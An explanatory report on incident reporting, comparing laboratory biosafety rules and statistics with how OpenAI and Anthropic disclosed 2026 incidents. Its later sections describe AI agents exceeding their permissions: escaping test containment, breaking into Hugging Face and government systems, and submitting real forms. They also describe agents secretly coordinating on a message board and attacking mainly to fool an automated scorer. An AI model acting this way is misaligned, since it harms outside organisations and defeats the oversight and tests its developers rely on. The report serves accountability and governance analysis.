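| RIDDOR, the 2013 accident reporting regulations (Britain) | Employer | An accident that released, or could have released, a microbe likely to cause severe illness; an infection caught at work | Without delay, with a written report of an accident within 10 days | Health and Safety Executive | National accident statistics |

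The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs jointly with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), enforces the select agent rules. Laboratories can give the first notice by telephone, fax or e-mail, according to the regulation as reprinted by CustomsMobile, a website that carries federal rules. They then have seven calendar days from discovery to submit the complete form, according to the program's *FAQ*. Texas A&M missed both deadlines by about a year. Under APHIS/CDC guidance, clinical and diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a specimen have the same reporting duty.

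The NIH Guidelines cover microbes whose genes researchers have altered, whether or not the microbes are select agents. An institution that takes NIH money for any such research must follow the Guidelines in all such research. It has 30 days to report a significant accident, but staff must report immediately if a spill clearly exposes somebody in a biosafety level 2 laboratory or may have exposed somebody in a level 3 laboratory. The main sanction is the loss of funding, so a company without NIH money is generally free to ignore the Guidelines.

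These rules leave much laboratory work uncovered. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* finds no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties, apart from the rules on select agents, and notes that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research. Suppose a technician at a private American company catches *Salmonella* from a laboratory strain. *Salmonella* is not a select agent and the strain is not genetically modified, so neither set of rules requires the company to report her illness. Her doctor would normally have to report the disease to the local health department, but might never ask where she works.

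In Canada, the duty to report depends on the microbe, not on who funds the research. The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009), in the version in force since March 2026, requires licence holders to report incidents with microbes in the three highest of four risk groups, which include *Salmonella*. The reporting period starts once there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. This removes an ambiguity that arose in the SARS cases, where suspicion and proof came on different days. Workers must also tell the licence holder without delay.

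Canada's duty also has gaps, as it does not cover facilities exempt from licensing or untreated samples such as blood. Laboratories have been able to report those incidents voluntarily since November 2021, and the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting* counts 213 such reports. They include 139 reports of exposure, which affected 306 people, although the agency later ruled out 16 of the cases. Over a longer period, from January 2016 to September 2025, the agency received 573 mandatory exposure reports, according to its *Exposure Incident Trends in the Public Health Sector*. The voluntary reports involved a higher share of dangerous microbes than the mandatory ones, largely because hospital staff often handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it.

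British law goes furthest in covering near misses, since an employer must report an accident that could have released a dangerous microbe even if it did not. Separate regulations require immediate notice of accidents with genetically modified organisms. After the Birmingham case, Shooter's committee asked only for notice of dangerous work, so the law now goes well beyond its proposal. A dropped tray of smallpox cultures would be reportable today, but a dropped tray of vaccinia, like the one in 1977, might still not be, because vaccinia seldom causes severe illness.

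### The American policy of July 2026

The newest American rules add reporting duties, but the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, is meant to stop work whose potential benefits do not outweigh its risks. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announces "enhanced review and reporting requirements for all life sciences research", wording that might seem to cover accidents.

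*New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), written by a lawyer, describes duties that concern which experiments a laboratory does. The policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a category that includes experiments likely to make a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. If a project that federal reviewers have already examined may fall into that category, the researchers must stop at once and give notice within 24 hours. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must also report privately funded work of this kind every year. None of the duties Baer lists requires anyone to report a spill, an infection or an escape, and the policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged.

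The 24-hour notice could still reveal some accidents indirectly, for example if an investigation of an infected worker showed that a strain had become more transmissible. But the penalties may discourage disclosure. An institution that breaks the policy can lose its grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years, so it has a new reason to hesitate before filing an accident report that might lead officials to a wrongly classified experiment. Agencies have until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance on how they will apply the policy, so it is too early to know how strong this effect will be.

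### When an accident could cross a border

The International Health Regulations apply to governments and impose no duty on laboratories. A government should assess reports of urgent health events within 48 hours. It must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment if the event may be an international emergency. An event meets this test if at least two of the following are true: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A few diseases are always notifiable, including smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus and human infection with a new type of influenza.

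Whether the Regulations require the technician's government to notify WHO about the cracked centrifuge tube depends on what the tube held and whether she became infected. If she caught an ordinary seasonal strain, her government would probably not have to notify WHO. If she caught a bird influenza virus that does not normally infect people, that single confirmed case would require notification. If she breathed in the bird virus but did not become infected, or noticed the crack in time, the government would have nothing to notify, although the laboratory's procedures had failed in the same way.

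Governments must also share information with WHO about unusual events whatever their source, so a state cannot leave out an outbreak just because it began in a laboratory. But the Regulations do not require the state to let inspectors into the laboratory, and WHO cannot fine a government that fails to report. If the Beijing outbreak of 2004 happened now, China would have to notify WHO of the nurse's SARS infection within a day of assessing it. The institute would still not have to tell WHO about the two workers who had been ill in February.

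In 2024 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a resolution urging governments to improve their own rules and oversight for managing biological risks in laboratories. The resolution is a recommendation, so it created no binding duty to report accidents.

### What the reports add up to

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of theft. Eight of the losses were discrepancies in the records, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth. Laboratories offered medical checks or treatment to 945 people after the releases, and nobody fell ill.

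The 230 laboratories registered to work with select agents filed 83 of the 273 release reports. Unregistered laboratories filed the other 190, which accounted for 876 of the 945 people. These are typically hospital or diagnostic laboratories, where staff may work on a patient's sample at an open bench and learn afterwards that it contained something like *Brucella*. Several colleagues may have been in the room by then.

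Registered laboratories also seem to report smaller events. The programme agreed that 42 of the 273 releases posed little or no risk of exposure, and its figures imply that all 42 came from registered laboratories. About half of the releases those laboratories reported were therefore minor, which is what a regulator should hope to see. Unregistered laboratories probably had minor releases too, but many of their staff probably do not know that a small release has to be reported.

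The Federal Select Agent Program also states that since it began in 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of an infection with the plague bacterium he was studying. The program's statement excludes his death because the select agent rules did not cover the weakened strain he was using.

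Canada's figures cover a wider range of microbes and include more detail about each accident. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, count 185 incident reports for that year. Investigation confirmed 71 of them as exposure incidents, which affected 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected ones.

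| Year | Confirmed exposure incidents | Incidents per 1,000 licences | Infections, confirmed or suspected | Median days from accident to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 43 | 51.5 | 3 | 16 |
| 2017 | 42 | 46.4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2018 | 94 | 95.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2019 | 67 | 67.3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2020 | 40 | 40.0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2021 | 45 | 43.8 | 3 | 6 |
| 2022 | 40 | 38.2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2023 | 65 | 61.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
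| 2024 | 71 | 67.5 | 3 | 5 |

The last column counts from the accident itself, so it includes both the detection delay and the notification delay. A fall from 16 days to five could mean that laboratories notice accidents sooner, report them sooner once they know, or both.

The 2024 figure may also look slightly better than it should. Tran and colleagues extracted their data on 10 January 2025, so the data exclude any 2024 accident reported after that date. The longest delay for 2024 is 57 days, whereas one accident from 2018 took 2,062 days, more than five years, to reach the agency. The longest delay also gets shorter each year from 2021 to 2023, as expected if some late reports have yet to arrive. Late reports should change the median little, but they will probably raise the count for recent years.

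The worldwide review by Blacksell and colleagues found 309 infections between 2000 and 2021, or about 14 a year. Canada, with roughly 0.5% of the world's population, recorded 14 confirmed infections in the nine years to 2024, or about one and a half a year. At the same rate per head, the world would have about 300 infections a year. That estimate is too high, since laboratories are concentrated in richer countries. But even if all laboratory work took place in rich countries with 1.4 billion inhabitants, the Canadian rate would give about 55 a year, four times what the review found.

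The gap is unsurprising because the review could count only published accidents, and hospitals rarely publish cases such as a technician's food poisoning. The review is a good guide to the kinds of accidents that happen, but not to their number.

### More reports or more accidents?

Suppose a group of laboratories has 100 exposures in one year and staff report 20 of them. The regulator then runs training and simplifies the form. The next year there are 80 exposures and staff report 40. Reports have doubled although exposures have fallen by a fifth, because the share reported has risen from 20% to 50%. The regulator sees only the two report totals, 20 and 40.

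Infection counts can help show whether a rise in reported incidents reflects more accidents or better reporting, since a sick worker is harder to overlook than a small spill. In Canada, reported exposure incidents rose from 42 in 2017 to 94 in 2018, but there were six confirmed or suspected infections in each year. If the laboratories had become twice as dangerous, infections should have risen as well. Chance could hide a real change in numbers this small, but better reporting is the more likely explanation.

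Tran and colleagues are cautious about the more recent rise, noting that laboratories returned to normal work after the COVID-19 pandemic, which would increase real accidents, and that the agency taught people how to report through webinars, courses and inspections. The 2024 rate was above the 2016 to 2023 average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of laboratory. In 2024, government public health laboratories reported 262 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences, while private companies reported 11.5. Companies held half of all licences but reported six of the 71 incidents. They may well handle fewer live cultures, and Tran and colleagues point out that the public health figure is based on only 42 licences. But the companies' six incidents exposed an average of four people each, more than in any other sector. This is consistent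 with companies reporting only their larger accidents, though six incidents are too few to establish that.

Tran and colleagues conclude that nobody can estimate the scale of under-reporting from the reports themselves. Anonymous surveys can get closer because they ask people about accidents they never reported, but they are more common in hospitals than in research laboratories. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007, Makary and colleagues published a survey of trainee surgeons at 17 American medical centres. Most had pricked themselves with a needle during training, and 51% of those who had did not report their most recent injury to the hospital's staff health service. The most common reason was lack of time. Surgeons work under different pressures from laboratory technicians, but a needle injury is about as easy to notice as an exposure can be. If half of those injuries go unreported,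 the share is unlikely to be smaller for exposures to an invisible spray from a centrifuge.

### Why people say nothing

Workers often do not know there is anything to report, as with the SARS patients in Singapore and Beijing. Students are especially likely to fail to notice an accident. The 13 students exposed in Canada in 2024 had a median of zero years of laboratory experience.

People who do know may fear blame, and the reporting forms can add to that fear. In Canada a follow-up report must give the accident's causes, and reports for 62% of the exposure incidents in 2024 listed "human factors", which includes both lapses of concentration and cutting corners. A technician who files such a report may be recording her own mistake. The Taiwanese officer who hid his SARS symptoms was an extreme case of the same fear.

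Managers may fear losing grants, or a shutdown like the one at Texas A&M. They can also persuade themselves that an event falls just outside the rules. Words such as "significant" in the NIH Guidelines leave room for honest disagreement about whether a spill counts, and the people who decide would have to explain the spill if it did.

Laboratory staff in the United States can bypass their managers and report safety problems with select agents through confidential hotlines run by the inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments. The two offices together have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015. In 2024 they received only one, although 8,902 people had permission to work with select agents. Staff may have had few concerns, or resolved them with their own biosafety officers. Many may also not have heard of the hotlines, or may have doubted that a report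 from a laboratory with a dozen staff would stay anonymous.

### Confidential or public reports

Supporters of confidentiality argue that people tell a regulator more if they do not expect to be punished or named. Canada's Act partly reflects this argument by creating protected reports. A prosecutor normally cannot use what a licence holder or worker reports as evidence against them in a criminal trial, unless they lied or showed "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's safety. This protection does not stop an employer from dismissing the technician, and it does not cover decisions about the licence.

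Security is another reason for secrecy, since a public list of which laboratory holds which microbe could help a thief. The 2002 American law behind the select agent rules largely exempts laboratories' notices of thefts, losses and releases from federal records requests. But security hardly explains why CDC took so long to publish even the totals. It had been compiling reports to Congress on thefts, losses and releases since 2003 but did not release the programme's first public annual report, which covered a single year, until 30 June 2016 (CDC, *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released*, 2016). In 2017 John Greenewald, who runs an online archive of government documents, asked for the reports to Congress, and CDC (2017) sent him 38 pages within four weeks.

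Regular publication is still slow. The Federal Select Agent Program published its 2024 figures in September 2025 (*2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic*, 2025). An American accident in January 2024 was therefore published about 20 months later, and only as one of 273 in a yearly total. Canada published its 2024 statistics in December 2025. Regulators and other laboratories can use a yearly total to see where the risks are, but people living near a laboratory can't use it to find out whether a fever going round is connected to the laboratory.

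Journalists have sometimes obtained details that the totals omit. In August 2020 Alison Young and Jessica Blake reported for ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, on records they had requested from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Between January 2015 and June 2020 the university had told NIH about 28 laboratory incidents involving genetically engineered organisms, six of them with coronaviruses made in the laboratory. Unlike Texas A&M, the university had reported as the rules required. But NIH did not routinely publish such reports, so the public heard nothing and local people could not judge whether the university or NIH had responded well.

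The North Carolina records also bear on the fear that publicity will silence staff. The university belongs to the state, so anyone could have requested its accident reports during those five years, and it kept filing them. This is only one large university with an established biosafety office, and a small laboratory might behave differently. Still, the case suggests that an institution with a routine for reporting can keep reporting despite some risk of publicity. Confidentiality does not help a regulator learn of an incident that nobody reported, as happened at Texas A&M.

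Governments can publish the causes of incidents without naming laboratories, as Canada does. Its statistics cover the type of work people were doing, how much experience they had and what went wrong. Other laboratories can learn from them that staff often work with cultures outside the safety cabinet. The American annual report gives examples of causes but does not count them, although the programme reviews every release.

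NIH recently began requiring institutional biosafety committees, which review experiments and accidents at each institution, to publish their meeting minutes after approving them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet. Outsiders previously had to ask for the minutes. Neighbours can now check them for accidents without already suspecting one, but the change may also tempt committees to write shorter minutes.

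## How did AI developers disclose the incidents of 2026?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that AI agents they were training or testing had acted on other organisations' computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other agents got into an Australian government health portal and the systems of several private organisations, and one filed applications through a live US State Department visa form.

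Most of these disclosures began with Hugging Face, which publicly reported an intruder before anyone knew whose it was. OpenAI then found that the intruder was its own. Both developers reviewed their old transcripts, the logs of what a model writes and does during a run, and found incidents they had missed for weeks or months. Much of what the public knows still comes from the developers, and outsiders have checked only part of it.

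### Hugging Face: the victim spoke first

Hugging Face posted the first public notice of the attack, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on Thursday 16 July. It had noticed the intrusion "earlier this week", probably between Monday 13 and Wednesday 15 July, after the intruder had spent a weekend moving through the company's internal systems. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It had fixed the weaknesses, reported the attack to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists. It was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data, and advised customers to replace their access tokens.

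Hugging Face published a notice of the attack without knowing which model was behind it. A log of more than 17,000 events had shown that an autonomous AI system ran the attack from start to finish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, uses OpenAI's later report to reconstruct what happened next. The notice prompted OpenAI to contact Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

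According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks between 13 and 19 July and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

OpenAI has given two accounts of how it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its staff gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on the video. In that account, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.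 Both accounts can be true, since an internal alert may have started the investigation and Hugging Face's answer may have supplied the link. But OpenAI did not disclose in the July statement that it had needed Hugging Face's help to identify its own agents.

OpenAI's first statement was also incomplete. On 28 July the company added that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it was notifying the owners. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem at about the same time. Forlini dates it to 29 July, though OpenAI's 28 July update already refers to it. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the post-mortem, described an agent that "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do.

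OpenAI's own 37-page technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the company admitted responsibility. Forlini found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's report, with no code from the attack. It also left out the exact instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how far the agents went beyond what they were asked to do.

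### What OpenAI had seen in May

The August report also dated the start of the events two months earlier. According to OpenAI, agents that it meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, during a training run, and one of them reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May.

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a service on OpenAI's internal network. The security team opened an incident the next day, made repairs and let the tests resume. The people leading the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen an agent using it weeks earlier. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

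The detection delay therefore depends on which event is measured. Hugging Face noticed the break-in after two to four days, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents after nine days. But OpenAI's containment had already failed on 26 May, and someone at the company noticed within days. The public learned of that failure on 5 August, at least 66 days after the team saw it.

If the May episode had ended there, it would have been like a laboratory near miss, with no known harm outside the company. OpenAI had no general legal duty to publish it. The failure that mattered was inside the company, where the security team did not know what the agents were doing. If it had known, it could have made different repairs in July or kept the tests closed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The company conceded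 that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### Medicare: an e-mail to a public inbox

In the early morning of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

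Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach. OpenAI found it when it reviewed past training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The article draws on almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages, which a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for them. They make the Australian side of this case the best documented of any in 2026.

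At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox where the public can report security weaknesses. OpenAI said that one of its models had found a weakness in a Medicare portal, read parts of its internal files and created a small test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or deleted anything, and it offered to brief the agency's security staff. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, describes the e-mail as five paragraphs long.

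The agency checked that inbox once a day, so its staff read the e-mail about 36 hours later. They spent the following Monday confirming that the weakness was real. They told the national cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office heard only nine days after the e-mail arrived, and Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Albanese announced the breach from New York the next day, 24 September in Australia.

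Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It probably spent some of the four weeks establishing that the agent had not touched patient records, which was what the Australians most needed to know. But OpenAI could have written almost everything else in the e-mail in mid-August. It could also have sent the e-mail to someone more senior than the staff who monitor a public inbox. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

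OpenAI was responsible for 29 of the 43 days between its own record of the incident and the public announcement, and the government for the other 14. Government staff needed some of those 14 days to confirm the weakness and secure the portal, but Information Age reports that they also worried in the messages that OpenAI might go public before the government was ready. The government set up a task force and a rapid review, and a parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. According to Bot Mutiny, the agent or others like it had reached four Australian government systems in June, of which the portal was the best known.

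### Anthropic: three breaches, then a fourth

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its transcripts on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It told its testing partner, Irregular, and contacted the organisations on Monday 27 July. It published its account on 30 July.

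Anthropic took three days from discovery to notification and six to publication, much faster than OpenAI was with Australia a few weeks later. Detection took far longer, as the April incident had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed either. It was still trying to contact the third when it published, so the public heard about that breach before the organisation was known to have.

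The models were doing hacking exercises against invented companies. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developer intends, and contrasted them with OpenAI's incidents. However, Anthropic also reported that one of the three models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, and that another reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation.

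Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because Anthropic did not name the victims. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face could be checked immediately, because Hugging Face knew the facts and had already published its own account. Anthropic's most favourable claims, such as those about its models' state of mind and the victims' lack of awareness, rest on transcripts that only Anthropic and its partners had read when it published the claims. Withholding the names may well have protected the victims.

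Anthropic's first search, which covered 141,006 test runs, had also missed a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access too. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in September and said it had notified all affected parties. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, opens by recalling the three July incidents. Anthropic may not have finished scanning the new transcripts by then, but it had found a gap in its published count and could have said so in the post.

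The company next searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The company relied on Claude to decide what counted as an incident, so a blind spot shared by Claude models could have affected both the behaviour under investigation and the review.

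### Forms on live government websites

On 9 October Anthropic published a further group of incidents that it considered less serious. Its models had exploited simple flaws in websites, bypassed limits on access to public data and submitted forms they should not have. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies, which Anthropic did not name. The company found most of these cases by extending its July search to lower-severity behaviour and to tests in which it deliberately gave models internet access.

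A State Department spokesman confirmed that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public online form. All of them were incomplete, and the department had processed none. It said that nobody had compromised its systems. In one case Anthropic described, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a federal form but used the real one when the copy failed to load. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) treats this case as the explanation for the visa applications. It probably is, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) points out that Anthropic never identified the agency that received the form.

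The dates are also uncertain. The department counted 19 applications in August and one in May. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places both months in 2026. PJ Media, a partisan American outlet, reported that a State Department official said the 19 dated from August 2025. The White House said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, so the 19 applications went unnoticed for more than a year if they were filed in 2025, or for at most about two months if they were filed in 2026.

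Anthropic told the government before it told the public, although accounts also differ on which day it did so. PJ Media reported that Anthropic contacted officials on Thursday 8 October. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a unit that oversees AI development and safety, said on Friday that Anthropic had contacted it "earlier today". Both accounts could be correct if the company contacted different offices on different days.

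Anthropic described the events as having "minimal real-world impact", while the White House called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The word "fraudulent" suggests an intent to deceive, which nothing in the public record supports. Both agree that the agents sent forms to a real agency and that the agency processed none of them.

Anthropic also did not say how many incidents there were in total, according to *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese article that relays the Washington Post. The company said it did not name the agencies because some had asked it not to and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their sites. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, called the disclosure insufficient and wanted Anthropic to investigate the causes further. The article adds that the report appeared hours after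 Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for being slow to tell them about a false tip from one of its models.

### Cases that somebody else reported

The same article mentions that Google and Meta have reported similar incidents. Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an event that had taken place in May, at least three months earlier. Neither set of dates includes the day the company first noticed the incident, so the table below omits both cases.

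On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledged the incident in its post of 31 August and noted that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The incident embarrassed both organisations, and the one that ran the test disclosed it first.

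CNA noted in mid-September that researchers with no part in the tests had identified further incidents, which they attributed to agents linked to OpenAI. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which relays Bloomberg, reports that the research laboratory Transluce recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents thought to be OpenAI's. OpenAI had separately disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the sites of other US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. In the Education Department case, the link to OpenAI remains an inference by outsiders. Targets have little reason to investigate failed attacks, so cases like this one may be common.

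### The delays side by side

The table uses the same three delays as the laboratory cases. Ranges arise where a source gives only a week or a month.

| | First noticed | Detection delay | Notification delay | Publication delay | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet, 26 May | Late May, by a team at OpenAI | At most 5 days | No outside victim known | 66 to 71 days | Developer |
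| Hugging Face, 11 July | 13 to 15 July, by Hugging Face | 2 to 4 days (9 for OpenAI) | At most 1 day after OpenAI made the link | 1 to 3 days; 1 day for OpenAI's role | Victim |
| Australian Medicare portal, 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days | Government, which was also the victim |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | 24 July, by Anthropic | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days (third victim not yet reached) | 6 days | Developer |
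| Anthropic's fourth breach, January | August or soon after, by Anthropic | At least 6 months | Not stated | At most 2 months | Developer |
| Visa applications, May and August | Late September, by Anthropic | 4 to 5 months for May; up to 2 months for August, or over a year if 2025 | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 to 3 weeks | Developer, without naming the agency |

Victims seldom noticed the intrusions. Hugging Face, an AI company with its own automated monitoring, is the only outside organisation in the table known to have caught an agent by itself. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not notice, so they could learn of the intrusions only from the developer. In such cases, a developer that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose and would have looked better than Anthropic or OpenAI in any count of incidents.

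The column on who spoke first makes developers look slightly more forthcoming than they were. It lists Anthropic as first three times, but Anthropic started looking because Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents. OpenAI disclosed the May episode only after the July attack had forced it to investigate. Anthropic's publication delays are also understated, because they are counted from the day it found each incident. By then the evidence had been in its files for months, just as evidence had already been present in the blood of the Beijing laboratory staff in 2004.

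The fairest comparison of conduct is probably between Anthropic in July and OpenAI in August, because both companies had found a break-in through their own searches and the victims did not know. Anthropic contacted its victims after three days, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to write to its victim. OpenAI's task was somewhat harder, since it was also handling the Hugging Face investigation and reviewing billions of runs. But a large backlog is a reason to send a short warning early, as OpenAI has since more or less accepted.

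### What outside investigators were allowed to see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, rather than the planned two, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI invited the investigators back after they raised questions about the data and pointed out that it was incomplete. They eventually had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning.

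The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models went to Hugging Face for the solutions to their test. But METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Keeping the answers out of reach would therefore not have removed the motive.

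The OpenAI and METR accounts mostly agree on dates. Both place the start of the main message board on 8 July and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July. METR gives two dates for the launch of the test, 7 July in a footnote and 8 July in the text. The larger difference is that METR's account stops on 13 July, while OpenAI's continues to 19 July, when the company began shutting down the runs.

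OpenAI had set those limits. It restricted the scope to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The training incidents in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network and the company's investigation were out of scope. The investigators therefore had no mandate to examine who at OpenAI knew what before the attack, or why the July security response missed what another team had seen in May. The public has only OpenAI's account of those matters, where the company had the most to lose.

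OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000. It did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check the claims in it. There was so much material that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

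METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with developers, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It wrote that these considerations had affected judgement calls in the drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. Singapore's SARS panel could leave its most sensitive work to foreign experts, but METR had no such substitute because OpenAI alone controlled access.

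In July, Anthropic promised METR broader access, including all the transcripts of its incidents and the ability to query the models involved. METR was investigating by September, SecurityWeek reported, and Anthropic had already found a fourth incident while gathering the files. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse the data used to train them.

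## What must AI developers report, to whom and how fast?

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of their 2026 incidents though no law clearly required them to. No federal law requires an American developer to report dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as CNA explained in mid-September. General laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. Hoefer's article notes that Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, and the four-day rule would apply to it once it is listed.

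California, New York and the European Union have written rules specifically for AI developers. The table also includes two federal requests from October 2026 and a bill in Congress, none of which is legally binding.

| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
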